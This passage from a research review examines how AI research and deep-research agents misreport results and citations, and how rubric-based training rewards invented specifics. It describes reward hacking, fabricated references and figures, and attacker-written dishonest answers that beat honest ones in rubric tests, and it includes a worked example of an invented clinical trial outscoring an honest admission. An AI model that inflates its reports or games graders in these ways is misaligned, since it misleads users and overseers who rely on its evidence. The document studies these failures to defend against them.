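Their papers came from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems and submitted a paper along with their working files. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked each of the 135 submissions four times as the judge, and only 21 passed its integrity test. Eleven of those 21 were GPT-6 Astra's own submissions, and six agents had no passes. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the groups of agents in the same order on a sample of 30 submissions, but it was more lenient, passing 12 of them when GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

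Most failures involved a mismatch between the paper and the work it described. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Leaving out 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they sorted the rest as follows:

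- 158 had support in the agent's files.
- 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else.
- 6 appeared nowhere in the files.

An estimated 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed, after adjusting for how the sample was chosen. One paper credited its new method with a score that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

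Even the six missing numbers may not have been invented. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

However, some of the 47 could be inventions that matched a number in the files by chance. As a test, the researchers slightly changed the reported numbers to create values they knew were wrong, and 88% of these also matched something in the files. If all 53 unsupported numbers were invented and matched at that rate, about 47 would match, as the annotators found. The agents probably didn't invent them all, since many look like mix-ups, such as a standard deviation reported as an average. But the 81% may overstate how common misattribution is.

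Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor test of whether it's genuine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tries up to ten altered versions of the number and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them. The annotators found support for 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest had support too.

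Claude Opus 5.5 was less strict than the annotators when given the same evidence. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

The study shows that unsupported numbers are common even when no reviewer asks for more evidence. Because the benchmark has no review stage, the study doesn't show what a critique adds. It also counts individual numbers, whereas Jr. AI Scientist invented whole experiments. The two problems can overlap, because an invented ablation study may contain a real number copied from another run.

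Copying errors and invented results need different remedies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers directly from result files. Jr. AI Scientist already did this for its ablation tables, which greatly reduced copying errors. But copying can't supply results for an experiment that nobody ran.

### When the system can run the experiment

ScientistTwo, a research system from Google, can run the experiments a reviewer asks for (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026; not the Nam group that studied repeated mistakes in conversations). An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft out of 10. If the score is below 8, one agent turns the review into a list of experiments, another writes and runs the code, and a third adds the results to the paper. The system does this at most twice.

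In one case, a reviewer asked whether a method for improving predictions from tables of data would work with a second model. The system tested it on 50 datasets rather than inventing an answer. On the 30 classification datasets, the method won 4 times, lost twice and tied 24 times. The report describes this as a small improvement and states that the gains weren't uniform.

Running real experiments also raised the review scores. Across 49 papers, ScholarPeer's average rating rose from 5.2 before any review to 6.9 after one round and 7.6 after two. A second AI reviewer, which the system hadn't used for feedback, gave averages of 5.6, 5.8 and 5.7 at the same stages. Its average barely changed, but it would have accepted 69% of the papers at the end, up from 49% before review. Since invented ablations also raised scores for Jr. AI Scientist, higher ratings can't show that the additions were genuine.

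Nam and colleagues used an integrity audit that several of them had helped develop for an earlier Google system. The audit, described in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), re-runs the code to see whether it reproduces the paper's reported score, looks for rule-breaking in the code, searches for each reference in academic databases, and has a language model compare the method section with the code. When Meng and colleagues tested other research systems, up to 21% of a system's references were invented, and as few as 42% of papers had reproducible scores.

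ScientistTwo has three mechanisms for fixing such problems. One filters out code that breaks the rules, one corrects references using a web search, and one rewrites the method section where it disagrees with the code. Nam and colleagues added these one at a time.

| Mechanisms in use | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 1,840 | 39 of 50 |
| Rule filter | 19 of 1,817 | 38 of 49 |
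| Rule filter and reference check | 0 of 1,814 | 38 of 49 |
| All three | 0 of 1,814 | 49 of 49 |

The reported scores were reproducible in every paper, even with none of these mechanisms, as we would expect if a writing agent with real results has little need to make them up. But even with real experiments, about 1% of the references were invented until the reference check removed them, and roughly a fifth of the papers misdescribed their own method. The perfect results in the last row are less surprising than they look, because the mechanisms target the same faults that the audit counts.

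The audit can't show whether running the requested experiments reduced invention, because every version in the table could run them. A fair comparison would require giving the same reviews to a version that could only rewrite the text, then checking both sets of papers for experiments with no matching run. Nam and colleagues report scores for drafts written without the agents that run the extra experiments, but those drafts had not been reviewed either.

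The audit may also miss some of the experiments added in response to a review, which matter most here, because checking a paper's reported score doesn't necessarily cover them all. In Nam and colleagues' published sample audit, the re-run reproduced the main results and the ablation table exactly, but the audited paper had never gone through the review stage.

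## Does web search keep revisions accurate?

Web search doesn't reliably keep revisions accurate. In one test, five deep research agents usually made more than 90% of the requested changes, but their citations tended to get worse. A later study got better results with feedback about where to look rather than what to add, though it measured accuracy differently.

### How the revision test worked

Chen and colleagues gave 266 research questions to OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini), DR Tulu and Tongyi Deep Research. Tongyi's developers didn't train it to cite sources, so the citation results cover only the other four. Each agent wrote a report and then revised it after one of three kinds of feedback:

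- A content request named something that the report lacked. One asked for "a part explaining how S1 shows that smaller, high-quality datasets" can match much larger ones.
- A format request concerned layout or style, such as bullet points or bold type, and could not ask for new evidence.
- Self-reflection feedback was just the neutral instruction to reflect on the report and revise it.

The researchers then scored the citations in two ways. Let E be the set of claims in a report, E_cited the claims with at least one citation, and S the claims that their cited pages support. Then

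citation faithfulness = |S| / |E_cited|

claim groundedness = |S| / |E|

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 60 of them, and the cited pages support 45 of those. Its citation faithfulness is 75% and its claim groundedness is 45%. Groundedness equals faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims with citations. If an agent deletes citations at random, groundedness falls but faithfulness stays about the same. If it adds an invented claim with a citation, both usually fall.

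Neither score measures truth directly. A true claim with no citation counts as ungrounded, and a cited claim counts as unsupported if the page no longer loads. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that 3–13% of the web addresses such systems cite are fabricated. Chen and colleagues score a fabricated address the same way as a dead link.

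### Agents followed the feedback but lost citations

The table gives the average change in citation faithfulness, in percentage points, across the three question sets in the study.

| Agent | First draft | After a content request | After a format request | After self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 69.1% | −14.5 | −14.4 | −6.6 |
| Sonar | 74.5% | −19.5 | −33.8 | −61.3 |
| LangChain | 76.4% | −6.9 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
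| DR Tulu | 69.0% | −4.8 | −2.3 | −4.1 |

Claim groundedness also fell in every case except one, rising by just under a point when DR Tulu handled format requests.

The agents fully met 90–94% of the content requests, judged only by whether the missing point appeared in the new report. They also damaged parts of the report that the feedback hadn't mentioned. After a content request, they dropped or weakened an average of 31% of the points they had already covered, compared with 21% after a format request. Four of the five agents covered less of the rubric after someone asked them to add to the report.

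When the researchers kept making content requests through a fourth report, both citation scores declined over the rounds for every agent they measured. Agents also undid earlier revisions. By its fourth report, Sonar satisfied only 66% of all the requests it had received, even though every earlier request was still in its input.

### Did the content requests cause the decline?

The format requests serve roughly as a test of neutral rewriting, and they reduced faithfulness about as much as the content requests did. OpenAI's agent lost almost exactly the same amount after both, and Sonar lost more after format requests. LangChain's system and DR Tulu lost slightly more after content requests. Asking for missing content therefore can't be the only cause of the decline.

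The format requests weren't perfectly neutral, though. Some were for a glossary, a list of frequently asked questions or an analogy for each technical concept. An agent has to write new sentences to meet those requests, and may do so without looking for sources.

Starting again from scratch doesn't explain the decline either. An agent that ignored its first report and the feedback should, on average, write a second report about as faithful as the first. Something about revising seems to make the citations worse. The agents may search less the second time, or copy sentences from the old report without their citations, but Chen and colleagues write that they don't yet fully understand the causes.

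The counts in their appendix help distinguish lost citations from unsupported additions. Subtracting the number of supported claims from the number of cited claims gives the number that have a citation but no support. Subtracting the number of cited claims from the total gives the number of uncited claims. The next table shows the average change in each number per report. For scale, the first drafts averaged 64 claims for OpenAI, 153 for Sonar, 62 for LangChain and 85 for DR Tulu.

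| Agent | Feedback | Supported claims | Cited but unsupported | Uncited claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content | −9.2 | +2.9 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI | Format | −7.3 | +0.9 | +5.3 |
| OpenAI | Self-reflection | −4.5 | −0.8 | +3.4 |
| Sonar | Content | −29.4 | +21.7 | +0.3 |
| Sonar | Format | −54.0 | +17.9 | +4.4 |
| Sonar | Self-reflection | −87 | −14 | +71 |
| LangChain | Content | −6.1 | +0.6 | +7.1 |
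| LangChain | Format | −3.9 | −0.7 | +6.2 |
| LangChain | Self-reflection | +1.7 | +3.1 | +5.8 |
| DR Tulu | Content | −0.6 | +3.5 | −0.1 |
| DR Tulu | Format | +1.8 | +1.5 | −2.4 |
| DR Tulu | Self-reflection | −1.6 | +1.6 | −1.2 |

Sonar's share of supported claims fell sharply after self-reflection, largely because 68% of the revised reports had no citations. A report without citations has no supported claims on this measure, even if it is accurate. Support also fell among the claims that still had a citation, from 77% in the first drafts to about 40%. After format requests, 21% of Sonar's reports had no citations.

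LangChain's system mostly added uncited claims. In one example from the study, a user asked for more about the creative abilities and specialised training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The new report had more content but listed fewer sources than the old one. It also dropped the citation markers from its text, so a reader couldn't tell which source was meant to support which sentence.

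Systems made of several models can lose citations when one model passes its notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a coordinating model that paraphrased a researcher model's note but dropped its citation to Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders. In another case, a note cited one World Bank document, but the report credited the information to a different one. In both cases the information had a source in the notes, but a reader who found the citation missing or wrong might mistakenly suspect that a model had invented the information.

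In all four agents, the number of cited but unsupported claims rose more after content requests than after format requests, by between 1.3 and 3.8 claims per report. This is a small sign of the problem this report is about, because we would expect it if requests for missing content led agents to write claims their sources don't support.

This is weak evidence, because these are net changes in whole reports. An old claim may have lost its support when the agent swapped one source for another, or a new claim may be true but have the wrong page attached. The new-claim support rate would settle this, but calculating it requires matching the claims in each revision with those in the first draft.

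The checker may also have made mistakes. To save money, the researchers had a small model summarise each web page before the checker read it, and a summary can omit the sentence that supports a claim. People agreed with about 96% of the coverage judge's verdicts in a sample, but the sample didn't include verdicts on citations.

### Two fixes that protected content but not citations

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to make revisions less destructive on 75 questions, with the agents from OpenAI and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into an edit plan that specified exactly where to make each change, and the agent had to leave everything else alone. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report and could run up to ten Google searches.

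The edit plan and the separate reviser both preserved more of the old content. After content requests, OpenAI's agent damaged 29.6% of the points it had already covered, compared with 16.1% with the edit plan and 10.7% with the reviser. But its citation faithfulness fell further, by 26.3 points with the edit plan and 30.4 with the reviser, compared with 22.2 with neither. DR Tulu's citation faithfulness rose by 1.3 points with the edit plan but fell by 8.4 with the reviser, compared with a fall of 4.1 with neither.

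The reviser also removed citations when asked only to change the format. On DR Tulu's reports, faithfulness fell by only 1.4 points, while groundedness fell by 20.1. Groundedness depends on both faithfulness and the share of claims with a citation, so that share must have fallen from about three-quarters to about half.

A reviser that leaves most of the content alone can still damage the evidence for it, so an instruction to change only the relevant passages may need an explicit rule about keeping their citations.

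### Feedback about where to look

Sabharwal and colleagues tested feedback on the research process rather than on missing content. A critic model used the rubric criteria a report had met and missed to infer what had gone wrong with the research. For example, a report that covered a law in general terms but missed its main provisions had probably relied on summaries. The critic then gave advice on two or three themes. Its instructions barred it from naming specific papers, giving figures or telling the agent the right answer.

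One task was to review research and regulation on deepfakes. The critic told the agent to find the primary legal texts, work from their provisions, and give figures for how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. The next report included the EU AI Act's formal identifier, its relevant duties, the date they take effect, and the size of the drop in detector performance. The overall score rose from 50 to 79.

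The study ran three models in LangChain's system on 50 research tasks. GPT-5.2 scored the reports, and the table gives three of its measures, each out of 100. The last column shows the further change after a second round of feedback.

| Model | Measure | First draft | After self-reflection | After one round of process feedback | Further change in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Factual accuracy | 37.2 | +2.7 | +13.5 | +1.5 |
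| GPT-4.1-mini | Breadth and depth | 40.0 | +2.4 | +30.0 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Citation quality | 40.9 | +3.4 | +10.3 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Factual accuracy | 43.1 | +0.5 | +10.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Breadth and depth | 45.2 | +1.9 | +22.9 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Citation quality | 47.1 | +3.1 | +8.2 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Factual accuracy | 56.5 | −2.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Breadth and depth | 61.0 | +7.4 | +16.3 | +6.6 |
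| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Citation quality | 63.7 | −5.1 | +5.2 | +0.9 |

One round of process feedback raised all nine scores. But after self-reflection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reports had more breadth and depth but were less accurate and had worse citations, and their average length grew from about 5,800 words to 8,200. We'd expect roughly these changes if the agent had padded its reports with unreliable material.

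But the losses were small. Across all the tasks, the model lost a net 18 of 1,052 factual accuracy criteria and 4 of 254 citation criteria. The unweighted share of citation criteria it met, averaged by task, barely changed. Most of the 5.1-point drop therefore comes from the weight the rubric gave to the criteria the model lost.

The number of searches doesn't explain why process feedback worked better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran about 32 searches per report after either kind of feedback, but its factual accuracy fell after self-reflection and rose after process feedback. It did visit more pages after process feedback, about 630 compared with 380 after self-reflection. Process feedback may have made the searches more useful by indicating what kind of source to look for.

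The second round had mixed results, largely because the agents rewrote their reports from scratch. GPT-4.1 reused 27% of the web addresses cited in its previous report and no longer met 24% of the criteria it had met before. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reused 54% of its addresses and lost 9% of the criteria. With just three models, other differences between them could also explain why some lost more criteria than others.

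### Can we compare the two kinds of feedback?

An agent can satisfy a request for content, such as "add a section on detection in the real world", by writing a plausible section from memory, even if its searches find nothing. If it is instead advised to read the primary legal texts, it has to open them to comply, which gives it material to quote and cite. It could still misread the texts or pretend to have read them, but the easiest way to comply no longer involves making something up.

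This is a reasonable argument for process feedback, but the two studies don't test it. Sabharwal and colleagues didn't include content requests, and their measure of factual accuracy mostly measures whether a report contains the correct facts experts listed in advance, which is different from citation faithfulness. A revision that adds five of those facts and five invented claims would gain points for the facts and lose points for the inventions only if the rubric penalised them. The critic also based its advice on the rubric the judge used for scoring.

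The self-reflection results show how much the choice of measure and tasks can matter. Both studies ran LangChain's system on GPT-4.1-mini and gave it the same one-sentence feedback. Chen and colleagues found that citation faithfulness fell by an average of 5.5 points, whereas Sabharwal and colleagues found that citation quality rose by 3.4. The set-ups also differed in other ways, including an explicit instruction in the later study to keep everything in the old report that was still valid. But since the scores moved in opposite directions after identical feedback, we can't attribute the better results for process feedback to the feedback alone.

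Process feedback can also call for information the agent can't find. In one of Sabharwal and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to analyse the cash flow of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges. The critic told it to use quarterly filings instead of annual summaries. The agent found the operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2024 but reported that the figure for the same quarter of 2025 was unavailable.

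That answer was honest if the agent's searches had failed, but the rubric required calculations that depended on the missing figure. The report's score for breadth and depth fell from 28.6 to 0. An invented figure would probably have failed the rubric's accuracy criteria, but it would have let the agent complete the calculations. The rewrite also changed a correct net income figure to a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt due in 2028.

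### Would newer agents do better?

Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones in late 2026. Chen and colleagues also ran a small test with o3-deep-research, a stronger OpenAI agent than the one in their main study. Citation faithfulness fell by 21.7 points after self-reflection, 14.3 after format requests and 4.6 after content requests. The test had only ten questions, so this order may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that content requests were the main problem.

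No one appears to have repeated the full test with today's strongest agents. The closest newer work is from the Chinese company Meituan. Its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that avoids rewriting the whole report. One editor model reads the full draft and identifies what needs to change. Other editor models then revise individual sections, using the facts and citations already in the draft.

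An enhanced version of this editor also received excerpts from the sources and instructions to check facts. The unedited drafts averaged 70.9 on two benchmarks. The first round of edits lowered the average to 70.2, but after three rounds it was 72.2. The team didn't report how often the cited pages supported the claims, so we don't know whether editing by section protected the citations. The enhanced version also combined several changes, so we can't tell from this test whether the source excerpts helped.

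In their first drafts, newer models still often cite pages that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions and checked each claim against the page it cited (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

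Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of times an agent could use its tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained almost as reliable and relevant as before. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to combine information from so many sources.

The percentages may be too low because the checker applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to support. The experiment also tested only first drafts, so it doesn't show how the agents would respond to criticism. But if the same pattern holds for revisions, a critic who simply tells an agent to search more could make its citations less accurate.

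## Does training on rubrics and revisions strengthen the habit?

A critique normally affects one text, but when developers train a model on critiques, the effects can appear in all its later answers, including those nobody critiques. In the best-studied case, training on rubrics made a model's medical answers longer and more complete, but judges rated their facts as less accurate. The studies didn't count invented specifics separately, so they are better evidence of what the training rewards than of how much the trained models invent.

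### How criticism becomes training

One method is to fine-tune a model to imitate revised answers, as Bai and colleagues did with constitutional revisions. Each training example pairs the original prompt with the revised answer and leaves out the critique. If a revision contains a made-up survey, the example trains the model to put made-up surveys in first drafts, and nothing in it shows that the survey was added in response to a request for evidence.

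No one appears to have measured how often models learn to invent specifics from training on rubrics and revisions. The closest evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 26,000 answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The process didn't include revision. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on criteria written by physicians rose from 54.1 to 66.3 out of 100, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. An exam score can fall for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the model invented more.

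The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the rubric provides a reward. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the verifier, marks each one against the rubric. The training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

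R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, which describe things a good answer has, and Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, which describe faults. The reward is therefore the weighted share of criteria on which the answer does what it should.

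In a constructed example, a patient asks whether a supplement relieves ringing in the ears, and the model knows of no trial. The rubric has three criteria:

- The answer describes a clinical trial and its result (weight 3).
- It advises seeing a doctor if the ringing continues (weight 2).
- It cites a trial that doesn't exist (weight −1).

Suppose every answer includes the advice about seeing a doctor.

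| Answer | Verifier's decision | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that it knows of no trial | No trial described, no fault | (0 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 0.50 |
| Invents a trial | Doesn't notice | (3 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 1.00 |
| Invents a trial | Notices, but still counts it as describing a trial | (3 + 2 + 0) / 6 = 0.83 |
| Invents a trial | Notices and gives no credit for it | (0 + 2 + 0) / 6 = 0.33 |

The invented trial scores higher than the honest answer unless the verifier recognises it as fake and gives it no credit under the first criterion. If unsupported claims had a weight more negative than −3, the honest answer would also win in the third row. No penalty would help in the second row, because the verifier does not detect the invention there.

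### Four training runs and a panel of judges

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. To study it, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, four times. They trained it on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, in each case once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers for evaluation but was not used in training. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of each.

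With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked which criteria the model had newly gained credit for. In medicine, all three panel judges rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share rose about as much as it had for the 7-billion-parameter model.

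Most of these mistaken credits are weak evidence about invention, because the verifier overlooked omissions rather than false statements. Typically, the answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic.

### More complete, less accurate

The medical run with the strong verifier is more relevant because its verifier applied the rubric fairly well. The three panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. They also rated the answers on a seven-point scale, again without the rubric.

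| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85. All three judges rated factual correctness lower, by 0.55 to 1.11 points. The strong verifier limited the damage. In science, overall quality fell by 0.31 points with it, compared with 1.65 with the weak verifier.

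The drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a larger share of false claims. The judges' instructions based the rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 3 for three or four. A longer answer with the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. After training, the model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and they contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones.

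Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was about zero, so length seems to explain most of the extra errors, as in Zhao and colleagues' biographies. But a patient is still worse off with four false statements than with two, even if the longer answer also has twice as many true ones.

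### Rewarding what an answer includes

A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, while an absence-based one rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A particular statement | 49.4% | The answer states how blood plasma changes in pregnancy |
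| A list of items | 17.9% | It gives at least three symptoms |
| Style | 11.3% | A layperson can understand it |
| Safety advice | 8.4% | It recommends seeing a healthcare provider |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | It discusses treatment options |
| Breaking no stated limit | 5.0% | It doesn't make up eligibility criteria |
| Being correct | 3.6% | It contains no medical errors |

The first five kinds of criteria are presence-based and carry 90.2% of the weight. The last two are absence-based and carry 8.6%, and the remaining weight is unclassified. Over the training run, satisfaction of the presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

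Nearly half the weight goes to particular statements listed in the rubric, which a random invention is unlikely to match. But the model doesn't see the rubric during training. It can improve its chances of matching one by making more specific statements, since a correct guess raises its score and a wrong one usually lowers it only slightly. This seems the most plausible way for such a rubric to encourage unsupported detail, although the study didn't test it.

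The researchers warn that their evidence is correlational. The model met more presence-based criteria as its answers grew longer and gained more errors, but this doesn't prove that the balance of the rubric caused the errors. They suggest changing the weights or adding criteria against particular faults, then training again. They also ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much results varied between runs. The model also met slightly more of the correctness criteria, rising from 36.2% to 39.1%, which fits the explanation poorly.

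The pattern was similar but weaker on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Completeness rose by 0.84 points and factual correctness fell by 0.42. Presence-based criteria account for less of the weight there (76.1%), but that can't explain the smaller loss of accuracy, because the researchers didn't train the model on those rubrics.

### Rubrics for questions with no answer

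When the evidence can't support the answer a user wants, a good rubric should reward an answer that admits this. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested in *ImpossibleRubrics* whether rubrics written by language models reward such answers. Each of their 169 impossible tasks supplies a few documents and presses for a conclusion that the documents can't support. For example, the question may rest on a false premise or assume a citation that isn't there. Another 48 tasks can be answered, since a rubric that rewarded every refusal would be useless.

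The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, with no hint that the task is impossible.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score that answer and an honest one prepared in advance.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring attempt against a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must include and must not claim.

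The attack succeeds if the answer breaks the certificate's rules but scores at least as well as the honest one.

One task required a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, because no trial existed, and another 30 for stating one percentage without hedging. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents gave no basis for an estimate, scored 36. The rubric rewarded a figure that the documents could not support, and the Sonnet model had inferred a zero probability from the lack of trials before the attacker did.

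Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks. Attacks succeeded on 8% of the rubrics from the best model, Claude Opus 5, and 26% of those from the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because attacks had already succeeded against at least two of three reference models, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Attacks never succeeded on those 45 tasks when the rubrics followed the certificates, so safe rubrics are possible, at least when the author knows what an honest answer requires.

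Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for testing three models.

The exact rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker for one set of 45 attacks, the success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. We don't know which checker was most accurate.

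The study also didn't train any model on these rubrics. The attacker could read the rubric, while Mahmoud's model had to discover what earned credit by trial and error. The results show that a high-scoring dishonest answer often exists, but not that a model would find it through training.

### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is one of three recent proposals to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. It argues that the main weakness of these rewards is adding up separate criteria, because an answer that misses the most important one can make up the points with easy extras. In a supporting experiment on existing answers to 300 clinical cases, before any training, naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

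The proposed method, ProRubric, has a model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the likely tests, and communicating clearly.

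The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with both kinds of reward and scored it on the physicians' criteria, which they had kept out of training. Training lowered the model's score from 54.1 to 26.0 with the ordinary sum and to 36.8 with ProRubric. Length alone didn't explain the loss, because limiting the ordinary model to answers 42% shorter raised its score only to 27.1.

The study didn't check the answers claim by claim for factual accuracy. On MedQA, the ProRubric model scored 65.1%, compared with 65.2% for the original model and 62.6% for the ordinary rubric model. That suggests it kept its medical knowledge, but choosing the right option in an exam is different from avoiding false details in a long answer. Another test scored whether answers separated supported claims from uncertainty, but the researchers averaged that score with scores for three other qualities.

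Grouping would help only partly with the invented trial in the earlier example. Suppose we put the criterion that asks for a trial in the same group as the one against fake trials. If the verifier spots the fake, the answer with the invented trial earns 2/6, down from as much as 5/6. But the honest answer also earns 2/6, because it describes no trial and so fails the whole group. The model would then have no incentive to invent a trial or to admit that it knew of none. To reward that admission, the rubric would have to count it as meeting the criterion that asks for a trial.

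### Hiding some criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. This is meant to stop a superficial trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, from earning reward every time.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score answers to questions from other benchmarks. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion model's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate couldn't keep rewarding the same trick, added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. They trained nearly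 all the configurations only once.

The evaluation didn't measure factual accuracy on its own. In medicine, it combined accuracy with completeness and awareness of context, and the pass rate for the combined category rose from 50.2% to 54.1%. In science, it included a separate pass rate for criteria about citations, and the 8-billion-parameter model met no more than 0.5% of these with or without dropout. We can't tell from this whether the model gave no citations, gave unsuitable ones or made some up.

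Random dropping could also remove the only criterion that penalises invention. If half the criteria are dropped at each step, a lone rule against fake trials has no effect about half the time. The researchers mention protecting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension but didn't test it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

The third proposal, RubricArmor, puts the rubric itself through a critique-then-revise loop (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Armor*; a different Yang group). One model writes a flawed answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a judge confirms that the flaw is serious. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the cycle repeats up to seven times.

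In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The revised rubric adds a check for the geographical error. Adding checks would also catch some invented specifics, if the attacker thought of them and the judge could recognise them as false.

Judging with rubrics from RubricArmor identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, 3.1 percentage points more than the best competing method. Three small models trained with these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results measure preferences and win rates, not factual accuracy, although some of the nine test sets cover subjects with right answers, such as mathematics.

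The study also compared two kinds of critique. When the attacker only described possible flaws, without writing an answer to demonstrate them, the revised rubrics scored 71.7%, barely above the unrevised rubrics' 70.1%. On one set of difficult conversations, the revised rubrics did worse. The researchers suggest that fixes for unconfirmed flaws can penalise good answers. The full system's critiques were closer to grounded critique because they were based on an answer that had exploited a flaw in the rubric, though the judge that confirmed the flaw was still a language model.

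### Training effects and single revisions

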